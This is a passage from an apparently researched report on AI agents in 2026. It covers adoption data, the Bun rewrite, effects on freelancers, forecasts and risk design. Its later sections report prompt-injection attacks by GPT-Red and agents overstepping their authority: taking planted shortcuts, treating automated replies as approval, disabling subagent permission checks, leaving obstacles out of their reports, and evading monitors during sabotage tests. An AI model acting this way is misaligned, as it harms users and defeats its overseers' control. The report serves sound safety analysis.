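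| Running and deploying software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert in this study. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. "Verified" requires hard evidence, such as a passing test, so many of the other sessions may also have gone well. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did in over 90%.

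Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the results. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation. These make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, so the study probably understates how much agents do alone.

Surveys by outsiders mostly ask about AI in general. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who sits on Upwork's economic advisory council, said that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI so far (quoted in Upwork, 2026).

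### How did one engineer port Bun in 11 days?

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications, and developers download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Claude agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

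The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions up as a guide.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. Within two minutes they were undoing one another's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible.
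4. None of the new code worked yet. Agents then cleared about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents fixed failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms.
6. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output to look for problems, and when something went wrong, changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, agents had begun adding long comments to justify doubtful workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Much as in Anthropic's figures, the person decided what to do and the agents worked out most of the details.

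The tests made over a million checks on each platform, and they were written in a language that let them run unchanged on the new version. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because an agent left in a placeholder number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Bun's Rust version was still a preview in July, but Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) found the preview's version number in an ordinary copy of Claude Code.

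At list prices, the tokens cost about $165,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's December prices, the same number of tokens would cost roughly $90,000 to $100,000.

Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Most office work has nothing like that test suite. A port is also unusually well specified, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner says the realistic alternative was not to do the port at all, so the agents did not take a year's work from three engineers.

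### What has happened to freelancers?

AI began to affect freelance work before agents were in common use. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) describes a study of nearly two million job postings in 61 countries, which found that demand for freelance writing fell about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Clients could paste a request into a chatbot instead of paying $50 for a blog post.

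*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 workers on the freelance platform Upwork through 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang compared fields where language models can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where they can do little, such as audio production. If contracts fell 10% for translators and 3% for audio producers (invented figures), they would attribute the 7-percentage-point difference to AI.

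After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed field fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters of the study, when demand in exposed fields also shifted towards cheaper workers. Workers' profiles, credentials and reputations became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their prices became more useful. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients care less about who does the work because they expect AI to even out its quality.

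The effect grew in 2025 and 2026 while agents were spreading, but chatbots were also improving and gaining users, and the study can't separate their influence from that of agents. It also misses workers who had closed their accounts by March 2026. If people in exposed fields were more likely to leave, the real fall was larger than the study found.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, is more upbeat. It finds that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that message. Losses elsewhere are still possible, because a large project to build an AI system doesn't replace the income of someone who used to write short articles.

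Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to IT Business Net. On Fiverr, a rival platform, the number of active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. These figures suggest that total spending fell by about 18%, though AI may not be the only cause.

Work on a Polish platform has also shifted away from small jobs. In the year to September 2026, its copywriting contracts fell by 12% and its translation contracts by 14%, but the value of the median copywriting job rose by over 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*.

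Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that some agents were also advertising jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork for tasks they couldn't complete, so far without much success.

### Why might people use agents less than they could?

Anthropic thinks people give agents less freedom than current models can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest runs in Claude Code grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic also contrasts those runs of about 45 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures a person's time rather than the agent's. Also, many 45-second runs may have been small requests.

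Checking is one reason to hold back. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, briefing the agent takes B and checking its work takes C. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the whole task. Using the agent then takes an average of

B + C + (1 − p)T

minutes, which saves time only if p is greater than (B + C)/T. With 5 minutes of briefing and 15 of checking, an agent has to succeed more than a third of the time on a one-hour task. On a 20-minute task, even a perfect agent saves nothing. This helps explain why programmers use agents most, since their tests make C small.

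Chatbots have the same problem. In a survey of 251 scientists, about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. The scientists still estimated that ChatGPT let them complete research tasks nearly twice as fast.

Permissions are another obstacle. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request passwords or other access, and 11% were to get approval. Employers may be reluctant to give an agent the same access as an employee, because the firm is still responsible if the agent sends a customer the wrong refund. Websites also block automated visitors or require logins, which can stop an agent from completing a task it could otherwise do.

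But some of the gap may exist because agents lack abilities that tests don't measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Even an agent with full access to a company's accounts would be tiresome to use if it had to be told every month that one supplier sends its invoices twice.

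### How accurate was AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made forecasts for OSWorld that can now be compared with real scores:

| Forecast | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | August 2025 | 60.76% in July 2025; 69.9% on 3 October |
| 80%, in a publicly available model | April 2026 | 75% in March 2026; 83.4% by June |

Agents therefore reached both scores at most about two months late. The comparison is slightly inexact because the forecasts were for the original test and the scores are from the repaired version. The scenario also predicted that a laboratory would privately reach 80% by December 2025, which outsiders can't check.

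That forecast of a test score was good, but it was much easier to check than a forecast of what agents would do in offices. Scores passed 80% without computer-use agents becoming a mainstream part of most people's work.

### When could agents do all of it?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel changed the forecast mainly because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years.

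Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, because a researcher can try many ideas and measure whether each makes training more efficient, without needing a deep new theory. If AI can do this as well as the best people, Patel expects it to make years of progress in one year, and so develop the abilities that today's models lack. As early evidence, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

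In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil argued that research also depends on computing power and experiments, so adding automated researchers alone would speed it up less than proportionally. The two dates are compatible because AI could match experts some years before it took over all their work.

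In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

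People disagree about whether that gap will close. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* argues that being very good at mathematics and coding may not make AI much better at other jobs, and points out that AI has gained little traction in most of them. Results so far are mixed. Claude Fable 5 could help port half a million lines of code but completed only about 16% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, though that was nearly double the previous model's rate.

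They also disagree about how far research can speed up without more computing power. If the returns from adding automated researchers fall quickly, the progress Patel expects to fit into a single year could take much longer, which would make Erdil's later date more likely.

The slow spread of agents in firms is harder to interpret. Bloom's survey fits both Kapoor and colleagues' view that the tools are good enough but firms are slow to reorganise, and Patel's view that the tools still can't learn a job. If ability is the main obstacle, use should jump soon after a much better model arrives, but it should keep rising gradually if the main obstacle is habits and procedures. The longest runs in Claude Code lengthened gradually, but that is one product over a few months, and its users had already chosen to work with an agent.

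## What risks come with the power to act, and would systems without it be safer?

An agent that emails customers on its own saves time when the message is right, but nobody checks the message for mistakes before it is sent.

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes side effects of this kind in some of its long desktop jobs. One agent uploaded a software project to the code-hosting service GitLab with a secret access key in one of its files. Another noticed that the disk had only about 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk. In a third job, the agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice after an unexpected prompt appeared, and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

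The benchmark's developers also reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. The second figure is hard to interpret. *StateAct*, the Salesforce system described earlier, did well largely by editing files directly, which many users wouldn't mind. Bypassing the interface is more worrying when the interface enforces a rule, such as requiring confirmation before a payment.

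### Hostile instructions in ordinary text

An agent has to read things that its user didn't write, such as incoming emails and web pages. This text goes into the same context as the user's request, with markers that show the model where each piece came from. Training teaches the model to put the user's instructions first, but this learned tendency can fail. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the agent is likely to read, hoping that it will follow them. If the attack works, a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer, but an agent with access to a bank account might make a payment.

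OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red to find such weaknesses. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a trial on a vending machine run by an AI agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new $100 item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. The machine's minimum price of 50 cents held, but it was too low to help much.

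OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, which earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the attacks hidden in outside content, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success against Sol and about 330 against Astra. That is a big improvement, but an attacker could still send 330 emails for almost no money.

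The security company Gray Swan tested the same two models with 1,810 attacks collected from its public contests. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker had an estimated 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Results vary far more between developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports later Gray Swan tests in which the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

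### Going further than the user allowed

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. For example, the agent repairing the expense sheet might find the file locked and come across a colleague's password in a shared folder. Using the password would let it finish the job, but the colleague never agreed to that. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage this unless it also penalises unauthorised methods.

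After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is very difficult or impossible. The testers chose hard security exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the equipment around each one. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

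The system card gives a slightly higher figure for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, along with results from related tests:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |

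Astra solved only 1.3% of the security exercises legitimately, so in nearly all its attempts it failed the exercise and still didn't take the shortcut. But OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services, so the absence of attacks doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The 19% in the second row mostly concerns low-stakes situations, but it shows that Astra does not always show restraint.

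The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found the opposite ranking. It gave the models a simulated security test and counted how often they carried out a complete attack on software outside the permitted scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after the institute clarified the scope in its instructions.

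Astra often requested permission first, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's requests got an automated reply to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had concluded in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warns that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation. Part of the difference may be skill, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Even so, OpenAI's zero looks much less reassuring beside this result, because Astra left one tempting shortcut alone but went far beyond what it was allowed to do in another setting.

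Anthropic reports similar problems at a much lower rate in everyday use. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore an explicit constraint. But it was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An agent that does this might release a file to someone who writes that the manager has approved it.

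While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, it started subagents with permission checks turned off. In all these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a long job can involve hundreds of completions, so the share of jobs affected could be higher.

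Developers can't simply train all persistence out of an agent, because one that gives up at the first error message is useless. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between staying in scope and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but OpenAI decided not to release it, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation.

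A user also needs an honest report from the agent to notice that it has overstepped. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the November models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports.

### Tool AI, an argument from 2012

The idea of avoiding such risks with AI that only gives advice is older than ChatGPT. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people but doesn't drive the car.

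Karnofsky described two programs that both use their data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, such as the speed of a journey. An agent then carries out the action, while a "tool AI" shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky thought that the institute had neglected tool AI, and that people could use tools to learn a great deal about powerful AI before anyone built an agent.

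Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). A driver can check a route, he argued, because it is short and the driver knows what a good one looks like. But a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps, with consequences that no reader could work out. The program would have to select which consequences to display, and doing that well would require an accurate model of what people care about, which is much the same problem as giving an agent the right goals.

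Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how well people can check what a machine proposes. Google Maps supports Karnofsky's more optimistic view, but the bathroom design in the Remote Labor Index, which had an attractive picture and a misshapen 3D model, supports Yudkowsky's. The danger also grows as systems become more capable, because they will produce more plans that their users can't evaluate.

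The writer Gwern Branwen objected on different grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that people would build agents even if tools were safer. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person to read and carry out its advice, so a company that lets software act will be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't. The other is that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or what to compute next will learn more than one that only answers questions.

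K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a way to have very capable AI without a single all-purpose agent. AI would consist of many services, such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a program, and developing new AI would also be a set of services. Some services might act as agents, but each would have a limited task, time and budget. Together, the services could do almost anything without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

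### What happened to Gwern's prediction?

Since 2022, developers have moved from text-only chatbots to general models with built-in computer use, much as Gwern expected. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", which it describes as always-on agents.

The performance argument has held up well in programming. The agents that ported Bun could run the compiler and see its errors, whereas a tool that only suggested code would have needed someone to paste in each error. Reasoning models also fit the argument, though more loosely, because reinforcement learning trains them to write out useful intermediate steps.

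The economic pressure hasn't removed people as quickly, since most of the tool calls Anthropic sampled still appeared to involve a person. Gwern was right about what companies would build, but the essay is less useful for predicting how soon users would stop supervising it. Experienced Claude Code users switch to automatic approval more often than beginners, which is the direction Gwern predicted.

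Drexler's picture has proved less consistently accurate. Most agents do a limited job and then stop, much like a service. But companies have merged specialised computer-use models into general ones instead of keeping a separate model for each task, and an always-on agent's job has no natural end.

### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues revived the case for non-agentic systems in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that very capable agents trained to imitate or please people could learn to deceive them or resist being switched off. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without trying to change it.

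It has two parts. A world model generates theories T that could explain the data D and gives each a probability. An inference system then answers a question by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. If two theories fit the data equally well and disagree, the answer should reflect that uncertainty instead of confidently picking one. The system would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, which doesn't make the sentence true. A chatbot trained to imitate people has less reason to keep those apart.

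The obvious reply is that a predictor becomes an agent once somebody adds a loop. A short program could list some possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the action a that maximises

P(goal | a, what has happened so far).

It would then add the result to the record and repeat. The predictor's weights wouldn't change, and the loop could be about as short as the pseudocode scaffold shown earlier. Keeping a Scientist AI non-agentic therefore depends on how its developers train it and on controlling who can connect it to which systems.

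The proposal still has value. Bengio and colleagues want to remove goals that a system might acquire in training and pursue secretly, and when a person writes a loop, that person at least chooses its goal. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks any agent's action whose estimated probability of causing harm is above a threshold.

For long jobs, the threshold for blocking an action would have to be very low. If it were 0.1% and an agent took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing harm, none would be blocked. The chance of at least one harmful action would be about 59%. A lower threshold would block more harmless actions. The paper is a research proposal, so it can't show that such a system would match agents on useful work or estimate harm accurately.

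Systems that only give advice can also do harm, because people act on it. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong instructions about a medicine may be hurt just as badly as if software had dispensed the pills, and dangerous technical knowledge is still dangerous when it comes from a system that can't use tools. Removing the ability to act helps most when the person would have caught the mistake, as with a misaddressed email, and much less when the person can't judge the advice or follows it out of habit.

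Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face take a narrower position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They object to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. People found the error by checking other sources.

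The example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of catastrophic decisions, but it is less useful for deciding whether a program should rename files without supervision. Coding agents already write and run their own code, as in Willison's session with the scrollbar, usually within limits set by permissions. Whether Mitchell and colleagues' objection covers these agents depends on how firm those limits are, and much of the practical argument is therefore about the limits.

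### What do limits cost?

Asking for approval is the most familiar limit. It costs time, and it only helps if the person notices the problem. Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, the mistake would take L minutes to put right, the person would catch a share d of mistakes, and each request takes c minutes to answer. Asking saves time on average if

d × p × L > c.

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and the person approving its actions catches half of its mistakes, the value of asking depends on how long a mistake takes to fix. When a wrong email to customers would take two hours to sort out, asking saves an average of 36 seconds, so it is worth a 15-second interruption. When a wrong spreadsheet edit would take two minutes to undo, asking saves less than a second. This is why many designers reserve approval for actions that can't easily be reversed. Asking about everything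 would also lead people to catch fewer mistakes, because they stop reading requests carefully after answering hundreds of them.

OpenAI tested such a rule in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The rule told the model when to pause for approval, for example before making a purchase. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that were harmful.

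| Outcome | Sol, no rule | Sol, with rule | Astra, no rule | Astra, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The rule greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but made little difference to the more careful Astra, whose data leaks didn't fall at all. An agent can easily recognise that a purchase needs approval, but one that attaches the wrong file may not recognise that it is about to leak data, so it has no reason to ask.

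The rule in this test was an instruction to the model. A check in the software is more reliable, but it still has to confirm that a person gave the approval. Astra treated an automated reply as permission, which shows what can go wrong when any text in the context can count as consent.

Narrow permissions can protect data even when the model is fooled. The agent that moved the Thursday meeting needed to send one email to three people. If its email tool refused any address that isn't on the calendar entry, a hostile message couldn't get it to forward the budget to a stranger. In 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft.

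But useful assistants often need all of them. An agent that handles customer emails must read messages from strangers, look up orders and reply. Somebody also has to set the permissions for each job, and an agent with too few will keep stopping to ask for more. If Lena is off sick and the budget review needs her deputy, the restricted email tool won't send to the deputy's address.

The ability to interrupt an agent lets a person give it more freedom without giving up control. The software has to enforce the stop, because a model that receives the word "stop" as text might carry on. Even a reliable stop doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If someone stops the calendar agent after it has moved the meeting but before it has sent the email, the calendar will be correct but three people will turn up on the wrong day. Designers can reduce this problem by having the agent prepare all its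 changes and apply them together at the end, though a long job may need the results of early changes to continue.

Someone also has to notice when an agent needs to be stopped, which is difficult when dozens are working at once. OpenAI uses software to monitor all of Astra's work with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The software can read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitoring during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

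Stricter limits during development take time too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage, and it acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. A competitor that skips such steps can release sooner, so the economic pressure Gwern described works against limits on agents as well as against tools.
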